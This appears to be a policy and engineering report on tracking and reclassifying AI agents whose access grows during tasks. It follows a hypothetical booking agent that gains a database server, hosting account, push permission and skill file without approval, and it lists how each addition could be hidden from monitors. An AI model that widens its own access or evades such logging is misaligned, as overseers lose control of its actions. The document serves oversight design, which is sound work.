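
Software calculates a risk score from six inputs: autonomy level, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, exposure to outside systems, how long memory lasts, and weak governance, such as a high-risk tool that needs no approval. The researchers filled in the file for 13 open-source agents and scored them with this formula and a second one with different weights. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both formulas put the agents in the same order. With only 13 agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The formulas gave the same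 label to only 6 of the 13 agents (46%). The researchers therefore recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, not to certify them. Both formulas also use the same file, so neither could reveal a tool left out of it.

The test of version comparison has the same limitation. The researchers made up to three random changes to each agent's file, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or switching off a log. The software found all 33 changes and identified the type of each. But the researchers made these changes in the record itself, so the test shows only that the software can compare two structured files. It didn't cover undeclared changes. If the booking agent connects a database server and nobody edits the file, the morning and evening versions are identical and the software finds nothing.

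Fingerprints can catch some changes that nobody declares. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes an inventory that lists each skill's version, declared permissions, dependencies and a fingerprint calculated from its contents. If someone edits a listed skill, its fingerprint won't match the inventory. An unlisted skill has no earlier fingerprint to compare, so the software also has to search the folders where the agent looks for skills. Chu sketches a broader inventory that includes fingerprints for tool servers, but presents no prototype.

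### What software can see

An observed record depends on logs, and agents often keep poor ones. *AgentRiskBOM* rates how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from an agent's logs and related records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0.

An access record needs to show which job each action belonged to, and even complete logs can leave this out. Suppose one developer asks the booking agent to build the page while another asks it to summarise last month's bookings. The log shows that the agent read the database and later published a file. If neither entry identifies the job, the log would be the same whichever developer's job included the database read. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that without a job identifier in the entries, at least two ways of assigning actions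 to jobs fit the same log. Because an approval belongs to a job, an investigator who can't match an action to its job can't tell whether anyone approved it.

Their remedy is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that adds identifiers to each call. Each log entry includes the time, the job, the person who assigned it, the agent, the tool and the kind of action, such as read, write, share or invoke. If the agent gives a sub-agent its own job, the entry for that job can point to the original one. The gateway doesn't record prompts or file contents.

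The two researchers simulated a company with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how much of a job's activity can be recovered without the gateway's identifiers. Existing monitoring tools attach a tag to each chain of connected calls. Grouping actions by this tag recovered only 6% of the median job's actions in work with parallel subtasks and 4% in work with many retries. It recovered all of them in a third kind of work, which the researchers attribute to how they set up the simulation. By design, the gateway's identifiers recover every call that passes through the gateway, but no others. Both researchers work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software.

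Mishra and Sharad also sketch a rule for noticing when an agent's access expands during a job:

1. Take the actions from the early part of the job and list each combination of tool type, action, resource type and sensitivity. This list is the baseline.
2. Compare later actions with the baseline, including those of sub-agents.
3. Pick out new combinations with a high impact, such as sharing something outside the company or writing to a sensitive type of resource.
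4. Check whether anyone approved wider authority for the job. If nobody did, flag the job.

In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the company's sales for a quarter. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, both plausible steps for this task. It then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Nobody approved wider authority, so the rule would flag the job.

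For an access record, approval should come before an agent's access expands. Mishra and Sharad define the problem as an expansion without an accompanying approval, but their sketch of the rule looks for an approval after the expansion, so a developer could clear a flag by agreeing to something that had already happened. The record should still include a late approval and the time it was given, because this shows that the agent had the access before anyone agreed to it.

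### The rule on the booking agent

Suppose every call goes through the gateway and the baseline covers the agent's early work, when it read and changed the repository, ran commands and downloaded from the registry. The rule would catch only two of the five additions:

- The 14 packages are downloads from the registry, which the baseline already includes.
- The database server holds a new and sensitive type of resource, and the agent wrote to it without approval, so the rule flags it.
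- Publishing the page shares something outside the company, so the rule flags it too. The developer had asked for the page to go online, so this is a false alarm if the request counts as approval.
- Pushing to the main branch is a write to a repository, the same combination as pushing to any other branch. The rule would ignore it even if the developer had refused.
- The skill file is another file that the agent wrote.

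The rule could also miss the publication. Mishra and Sharad's gateway classifies a call by the name of the operation, not by its contents. If the agent publishes by running a command, the gateway may record only that it ran a command, as it had been doing since the morning. A company that gives its agents a shell therefore needs a gateway that also covers outgoing network connections.

A baseline taken from the early part of each job can also hide new access. If the agent queries the database at the start of its next job, the query becomes part of that job's baseline. Splitting work into many short jobs has the same effect. Mishra and Sharad consider a malicious employee who does this, and suggest searching across all of that person's jobs. A simpler fix for access records is to use the declared record as the baseline for every job. The database server would then stay flagged until somebody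 added it to the record or disconnected it.

### Where the five additions leave traces

A gateway is only one source of events. The booking agent's additions also leave traces in ordinary files and logs.

| Addition | Where it leaves a trace | How soon | What hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 packages | The package manager's log, and the project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every package | The log within seconds, the lock file once the agent saves it to the repository | Installing a package only in the container, then deleting the container |
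| Database tool server | The agent's tool configuration, and an outgoing connection | At once | A configuration file outside the repository. New tools on the same server change neither trace |
| Hosting account and deploy token | An outgoing connection, the hosting company's own log, and Stripe's list or a confirmation email | The connection at once, the rest when somebody looks | Use of an account that already existed, or of a host that the company's other sites use |
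| Push permission | The code-hosting service's log, or a saved rule in the agent's settings | At once | Pushing with the developer's credential. A saved rule leaves no trace at the code-hosting service |
| Skill file | A file change in the folder where the agent looks for skills | At once if software watches the folder, otherwise at the next scan | A folder outside the repository, or a file that looks like documentation |

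The company's identity provider, which staff use to sign in to applications, would probably show none of these additions. At most it would show the developer's usual login to the code-hosting service. Outgoing connections are the earliest outside sign of the packages, the database server and the hosting account. If a connection is encrypted, though, the network log usually shows where the agent connected but not what it did there. The push permission and the skill file may not produce any unusual connections.

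Several of these traces disappear with the container, so the booking company should copy logs out of it as the agent works. Outside companies hold other traces. The hosting company's log, for example, would show when the account opened and what the agent published, but the booking company may have no login to read it. The booking company may also be unable to read the events that WorkOS recommends for agent registrations.

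In September, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finished guidance on protecting access tokens. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the guidance recommends logging how tokens are used and monitoring changes to permissions and settings. It also makes cloud customers responsible for reviewing permissions, so the booking company can't assume a provider will notice an unwanted grant.

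Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, points out that after an incident, an affected organisation has its own sign-in, cloud and service logs, while the agent's vendor has the step-by-step record of what the agent did. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, advises treating the agent's own version of events as a claim. A deployer can do the same when an agent reports its new accounts. These reports are useful, but somebody should check them against the network log.

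### Telling the agent from the person

Letting an agent use a person's credentials is the easiest way to set it up and also the most common way to hide an addition to its access in a log. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, told NIST that the agent's actions look the same as the person's in every audit log. If the booking agent pushes with the developer's credential, the code-hosting service records a push by the developer. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, makes a similar point about government systems.

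Giving the agent its own account solves part of the problem. Mishra and Sharad's format records an agent identifier that stays the same across runs, an optional identifier for each running copy, an identifier for each job, and the person who authorised the job. With all four, an auditor could tell which copy of the booking agent connected the database server while working on the booking page, and which developer authorised the job.

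An agent can keep its name while its access changes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to facts that software can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Services would check these facts each time the agent performs a critical operation. Log entries would then refer to a particular version of the agent. But the booking agent's new skill file and database server don't change its code or model, so the deployer would have to add skills and tool settings to the facts that services check.

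In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on whether the details of an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. It also asked whether access policies could change when an agent gains new tools, and how to make the agent's logs tamper-proof. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates them. It also warned that agents running on staff computers under local accounts are hard to list centrally. An inventory built from a company's cloud platform could therefore omit these agents, even if its other entries are accurate.

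*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have a distinct identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and software should record its actions in a trail that the agent cannot alter. This last requirement rules out keeping the access record in the agent's own repository, unless something outside the agent preserves earlier versions.

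Deployers can't yet buy a system that follows all ten. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet them, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre that runs the project, still gave its status as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

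### Log volume, privacy and false alarms

Storing the events is cheap for most companies. Mishra and Sharad's identifiers increased the size of an entry from 341 to 588 bytes. A company whose agents make 100,000 tool calls a day would store about 59 MB a day, or 21 GB a year. The largest workload in their simulation, 2 million jobs a day with 500 events each, would produce 588 GB a day. In a small test with real tool calls, the gateway added no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of them. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at full scale.

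Privacy is harder to manage. Leaving out prompts and file contents removes the most sensitive material, but the remaining entries still show which employee gave an agent which job, what files it opened, and sometimes an outside recipient's email address, and someone could use them to monitor staff. Keeping prompts would help an investigator understand why an agent opened an account. *AgentRiskBOM* also counts both prompt logs and how long a company keeps its logs in its audit rating, so a company that keeps less to protect privacy would probably get a lower rating. A reasonable compromise is to keep the event log for a long time and delete full transcripts after a few weeks unless there is an incident.

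Logs can also leak credentials. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, logs and files in Markdown, the plain-text format that skills usually use. Logging software should remove secrets before storing an entry. It can keep a fingerprint of each key instead, so an investigator can still see which key the agent used.

False alarms may be the largest burden, because a person has to read each one. Mishra and Sharad didn't test the accuracy of their rule, but an invented example shows why accuracy matters. Suppose agents do 1,000 jobs a day and 10 of these include a high-impact addition that nobody approved. If the rule catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 5% of the other 990 jobs, staff get about 59 alerts a day, and only about one in seven is real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would make about half the alerts real. The company could do this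 partly by recording what each request already allows, so that an agent doesn't raise an alert by publishing a page that a developer asked it to publish.

### Comparing the two records

At the end of each task, and at regular intervals for an agent that runs continuously, software can compare the two records and sort every item into one of four cases.

| Declared | Observed | Example from the booking agent | What to do |
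|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Writing to the repository | Check that the calls stayed within the entry's scope |
| Yes | No | Push permission that the agent hasn't used since the page went online | Withdraw it, or find out whether the agent uses it through a route that nobody logs |
| No | Yes | Connection to the hosting company | Find out who approved it, then add it or block it |
| No | No | The developer's cloud key | Search for it |

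The second case is ambiguous because an unused permission looks the same as one whose use isn't logged. Mishra and Sharad suggest treating a lack of log entries for a listed tool as a possible sign that an agent is bypassing the gateway. That works for a tool the agent needs every day, but not for a push permission it might use once a month. The code-hosting service's own log would show whether the agent had used that permission, provided the agent has its own account there.

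In the third case, software can draft the new entry from the event, with the time, the job and the address the agent connected to. A person still has to add the reason, the owner and the end date, since an event log doesn't contain them. The draft should keep both the date the agent first used the access and the date somebody declared it. The gap between them measures how far the declared record lags behind the agent, and a company could track it across all its agents. The company decides separately how large a change has to be before someone classifies the agent again.

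In the fourth case, no person or event has revealed the access, so the deployer has to repeat the first assessment's search of the container, including its network connections and the machine's own identity. That search would find the cloud key on the first day, before the agent had used it, and the company could then cancel the key at the cloud provider.

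## Deciding when to classify the agent again

The booking company can compare the declared and observed records to see what has changed, but it still has to decide which changes require a new classification. It could classify the agent by its access ceiling and enforce that ceiling, reassess the agent whenever a listed event occurs, or reassess it on fixed dates.

### Classifying by an enforced ceiling

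Suppose the company bases the tier on a ceiling that includes only the repository and the package registry and excludes pushes to the main branch. The 14 packages fall under this ceiling, so the tier stays accurate without a review. But under the method of Liu and colleagues, a skill file that lasts between sessions is enough to make the agent high risk, so the company must either accept that tier from the morning or wipe the agent's folder after each task.

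The agent can't get the database server, the hosting account or the push permission unless someone raises the ceiling, so it has to stop mid-task and wait. Putting recurring needs under the ceiling in advance reduces the delay. For instance, if the company provided a database of invented bookings and a key that publishes only to a test site, the task would need a person's decision only when the page is ready to go live.

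Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this locking down the operating scope in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. They think it suits work such as answering customers' questions or processing claims, which needs more flexibility than ordinary software offers. It also makes the agent far less general-purpose.

The ceiling itself needs a new assessment when someone raises it or finds that it doesn't hold, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. Reid and colleagues recommend containment testing, in which testers take the model's place and try to break out of the agent's restrictions. The booking company should run these tests after every change to the container or its network rules, and at regular intervals, because a limit can fail without anyone editing it.

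### Reassessing after listed events

Liu and colleagues advise reassessing after every change, which could take a lot of staff time. Suppose the company's agents do 40 tasks a day, each task brings five additions, and each review takes ten minutes. That is 200 reviews a day, or more than 33 hours of work. If one person can do 30 careful reviews a day, which takes five hours, the company needs seven reviewers.

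A shorter list of triggers might include only new credentials, new outside services and wider write access. For the booking page, the agent would then be classified again when it gained the database server, the hosting account with its token, or the push permission, but not when it gained the packages or the skill file.

| What the company reviews | Reviews a day | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every addition | 200 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
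| Triggers only, if every task is like the booking page | 120 | 20 hours |
| Triggers only, if one task in four is like it | 30 | 5 hours |
| Triggers only, if one task in eight is like it | 15 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

The triggers alone remove just two-fifths of the work. The rest of the saving depends on the assumption, in the last two rows, that routine tasks such as correcting a line of text add only packages and saved files. One reviewer is enough if no more than a quarter of tasks resemble the booking page, and the company could check that with a week of logs.

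Withdrawing access at the end of each task could increase the number of reviews again, because the next task that publishes a page will need a new token. The company can avoid this by comparing each event with the classification instead of with the agent's current access. A new token then needs no review if it has the same scope, owner and lifetime as an approved one.

Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum review load per person for each risk tier. They also suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers would probably become less careful as the day went on, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts.

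The triggers have to match the scheme used to assign the tier. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, these three triggers miss the skill file, which raises the agent's tier, and catch the push permission, which doesn't raise it by itself. A better list would name, for each dimension of the scheme, the event that would raise its score.

Some triggers for classifying the agent again occur in somebody else's system, such as a new tool on the database server. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a harder case in an invented hospital. One program estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert the ward. A routine update improves the first program, but the second may then perform worse because it receives estimates unlike those it was tested on. A list of triggers should therefore include changes to any system whose output the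 agent relies on.

### Reassessing on a calendar

Reviewing on fixed dates takes the least work. If the company has ten agents and spends two hours on each every four weeks, the work averages an hour per working day. But at 200 additions a day, 4,000 accumulate between reviews, and each waits an average of ten working days for review. A reviewer who looks only at current access would also miss almost all short-lived additions. A temporary hosting account that lasts an hour has about a 1 in 670 chance of existing when the review takes place.

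A calendar does catch problems that produce no event, such as the developer's forgotten cloud key or a push permission whose purpose has ended.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving versions of an agent's tool list, memory and policies at set intervals, monitoring its behaviour against what the first assessment covered, and reassessing automatically when the difference passes a threshold. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run anyway, nobody can tell ordinary variation from a lasting change without the saved versions.

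The booking company should rely mainly on the ceiling and classify the agent again whenever the ceiling changes. The four-weekly review can then focus on testing the limits and searching for forgotten credentials, which takes far less time than reading through 4,000 additions.

### Whether the classification means anything

The case that a deployment classification is meaningless starts with conventional risk management, which, according to Reid and colleagues, requires someone to list every activity in advance and assess each one. This doesn't work for an agent with a broad scope, because nobody can list everything it might do and its behaviour isn't deterministic. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. *Mind The Gap* (2026) similarly objects that the EU AI Act regulates a system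 by its intended purpose, although an agent finds routes to its goal that nobody programmed.

The booking agent supports this argument, since its medium rating was accurate only until the afternoon. Rating it high risk from the start would have avoided the error, but the same caution would put nearly every agent with a shell and a browser in the top tier. The label would then be no help in deciding which agents to approve. Even an accurate label doesn't cover the harm an agent can do by combining permitted calls.

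The company can set an upper limit on the agent's access without listing everything the agent might do. It can't predict what code the agent will write, but it can check that the container can connect to only two addresses and that its credential can't change the main branch. The undecidability result from 1976 doesn't prevent this, because the company can set its own access rules. If the limit is accurate, it also bounds the damage the agent can do, however strangely the agent behaves.

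Which side is right depends on how much open-ended access the agent's job needs. A coding agent that needs one repository and a package mirror can have a low ceiling, and its classification is informative as long as that ceiling holds. A personal assistant with a browser and its user's mailbox can reach much of what the user can reach online, so its ceiling is high and its classification is not very informative. Reid and colleagues don't take either side. They say that constraining an agent until it fits a traditional assessment can be valuable but limits it to narrower, more procedural work, and they treat the assessment of general-purpose agents as an open problem.

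### Approving plans, or building a track record

Reid and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. In one, the agent submits each plan for approval, so the company assesses the plan instead of everything the agent might do. At ten minutes a plan, reviewing the plans for 40 tasks a day would take 6 hours 40 minutes. That is more time than the triggers would take if a quarter of tasks resemble the booking page, but a fifth of the time needed to review every addition.

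People also seem to read plans more carefully than permission prompts, judging by how often Claude Code's users reject each. But plans can change partway through a task, as the booking agent's did. If a quarter of tasks need a revised plan, the daily total rises to 50 reviews, which take 8 hours 20 minutes. An approved plan acts as a ceiling for one task, and something outside the agent has to enforce it, just as with a permanent ceiling.

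The other possibility is to treat the agent like an apprentice and collect evidence over time that it is fit for the work. At 40 tasks a day, the company would have the 299 clean runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% in less than eight working days. But those runs count only for similar tasks, and they no longer apply once the agent has a new model or skill file, because it is then a different agent. Reid and colleagues add that the comparison with an apprentice is incomplete because nobody can discipline an AI or hold it answerable. A track record is a reasonable basis for raising a ceiling a little, but not for removing it.

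### Changes under the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem with other products that change after sale. The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Before such a system is sold or put into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment.

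These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) confirms the December date for credit scoring. The August date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43*, paragraph 4, requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. *High-Risk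 AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law treats the result as a new system, so the provider has to wait for a new certificate.

When an agent gains a tool, a deployer can rescore only the dimensions that the tool affects. This borrows from the EU's general guide to product rules, which lets a company skip tests on anything a change doesn't affect, according to Schnurr's paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A ten-minute review would be unrealistic if the deployer had to rescore every dimension.

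Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Schnurr stresses that such changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

### Whether an agent's own additions count

The booking agent probably isn't high risk under the Act, since Nannini and colleagues list only transparency duties for coding agents, plus cybersecurity rules if their code goes into certain products. The company can reassess it at any time. An agent that screens job applicants is high risk, and whether it may add tools for itself is a legal question. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new versions of software libraries among the changes that can matter, so an agent's package updates may count.

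| What a recruiting agent adds or changes | Is it a substantial modification? | Whose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a tool from a catalogue that the provider tested and documented | No | Nannini and colleagues |
| Gains an outside tool that the assessment didn't foresee | Yes, if it affects compliance | Schnurr |
| Upgrades a library | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | *Update Opacity* |
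| Builds up memory that shifts how it works | Unsettled, and the hardest case | Nannini and colleagues |
| Ranks staff for promotion instead of outside applicants | Probably yes | Schnurr |

The exception for learning systems seems to cover only some of these changes. The European Commission's recital describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. A skill the agent writes for itself fits that description fairly well. A new account with an outside company doesn't, because it lets the agent do something it couldn't do before. But a provider may not need the exception, since a change it foresaw and assessed isn't substantial under Article 3(23).

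In practice, a provider benefits if the first assessment covers every tool the agent may later use. Schnurr points out that providers choose how broadly to define that assessment. If a provider assesses a recruiting agent with 30 tools, the agent can start with five and use the other 25 later without a new assessment. But the provider has to show that the agent complies with the rules when it uses any of the 30. An assessor could not test compliance for a category such as "any tool the agent finds useful."

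Writers disagree about what happens outside such a catalogue. Nannini and colleagues take the strictest view, that nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if the provider can't trace how its behaviour drifts. They described this as current law in April, before the amendments, so it now matters mainly from December 2027. They also think the underlying product law suits agents badly, because it is designed for separate updates and an agent can change continuously.

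*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* describes credit agents that can change only the software around the model, with the provider testing and recording each version, and proposes this as a way to meet Article 43(4). No regulator has endorsed the design. *Mind The Gap* argues that the Act's reliance on a fixed purpose is a basic flaw that better records wouldn't fix.

Responsibility is also unclear when an agent modifies itself. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Schnurr argues that the rule about purpose fits badly when the purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour and nobody chose it. Another problem is that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with.

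The rule also gives deployers a reason to describe changes as small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a deployer who adjusts a model through its prompts instead of retraining it, then argues that the system hasn't really changed, even if the effect is the same as retraining. A deployer could make a similar argument about a skill file. Data protection law leaves less room for this argument. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority said in February 2026 that an agent's autonomy doesn't shift responsibility away from the organisation that deploys it.

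### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for changes planned in advance, though only for medical devices. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its first application to sell a device, and can later make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, according to law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA first issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

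Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. An agent's own additions could fit if the manufacturer can name them and specify a test that each must pass before use. Additions the agent comes up with itself during a task would not fit, because the FDA authorises particular changes and not a general ability to make them.

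For agents outside medicine, no US equivalent is in sight. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, which looks at lending, found no template from US supervisors for controlling changes in agents. Nothing stops a deployer from using the FDA's format voluntarily, though. The booking company's plan might begin like this:

| Planned change | Check before use | Effect on the classification |
|---|---|---|
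| Install packages from the company's mirror | Compare the installed versions with the reviewed list | None |
| Connect the test database server | Compare its tools with the approved list, and confirm that it holds only invented bookings | One more outside service, already counted in the tier |
| Publish to the test site | Try the same key on the live site and see it refused | One more credential, already counted in the tier |

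The agent would need a new classification before using any other addition. That includes an account with a host it chose itself, because the company can't define a check for a service it hasn't identified.
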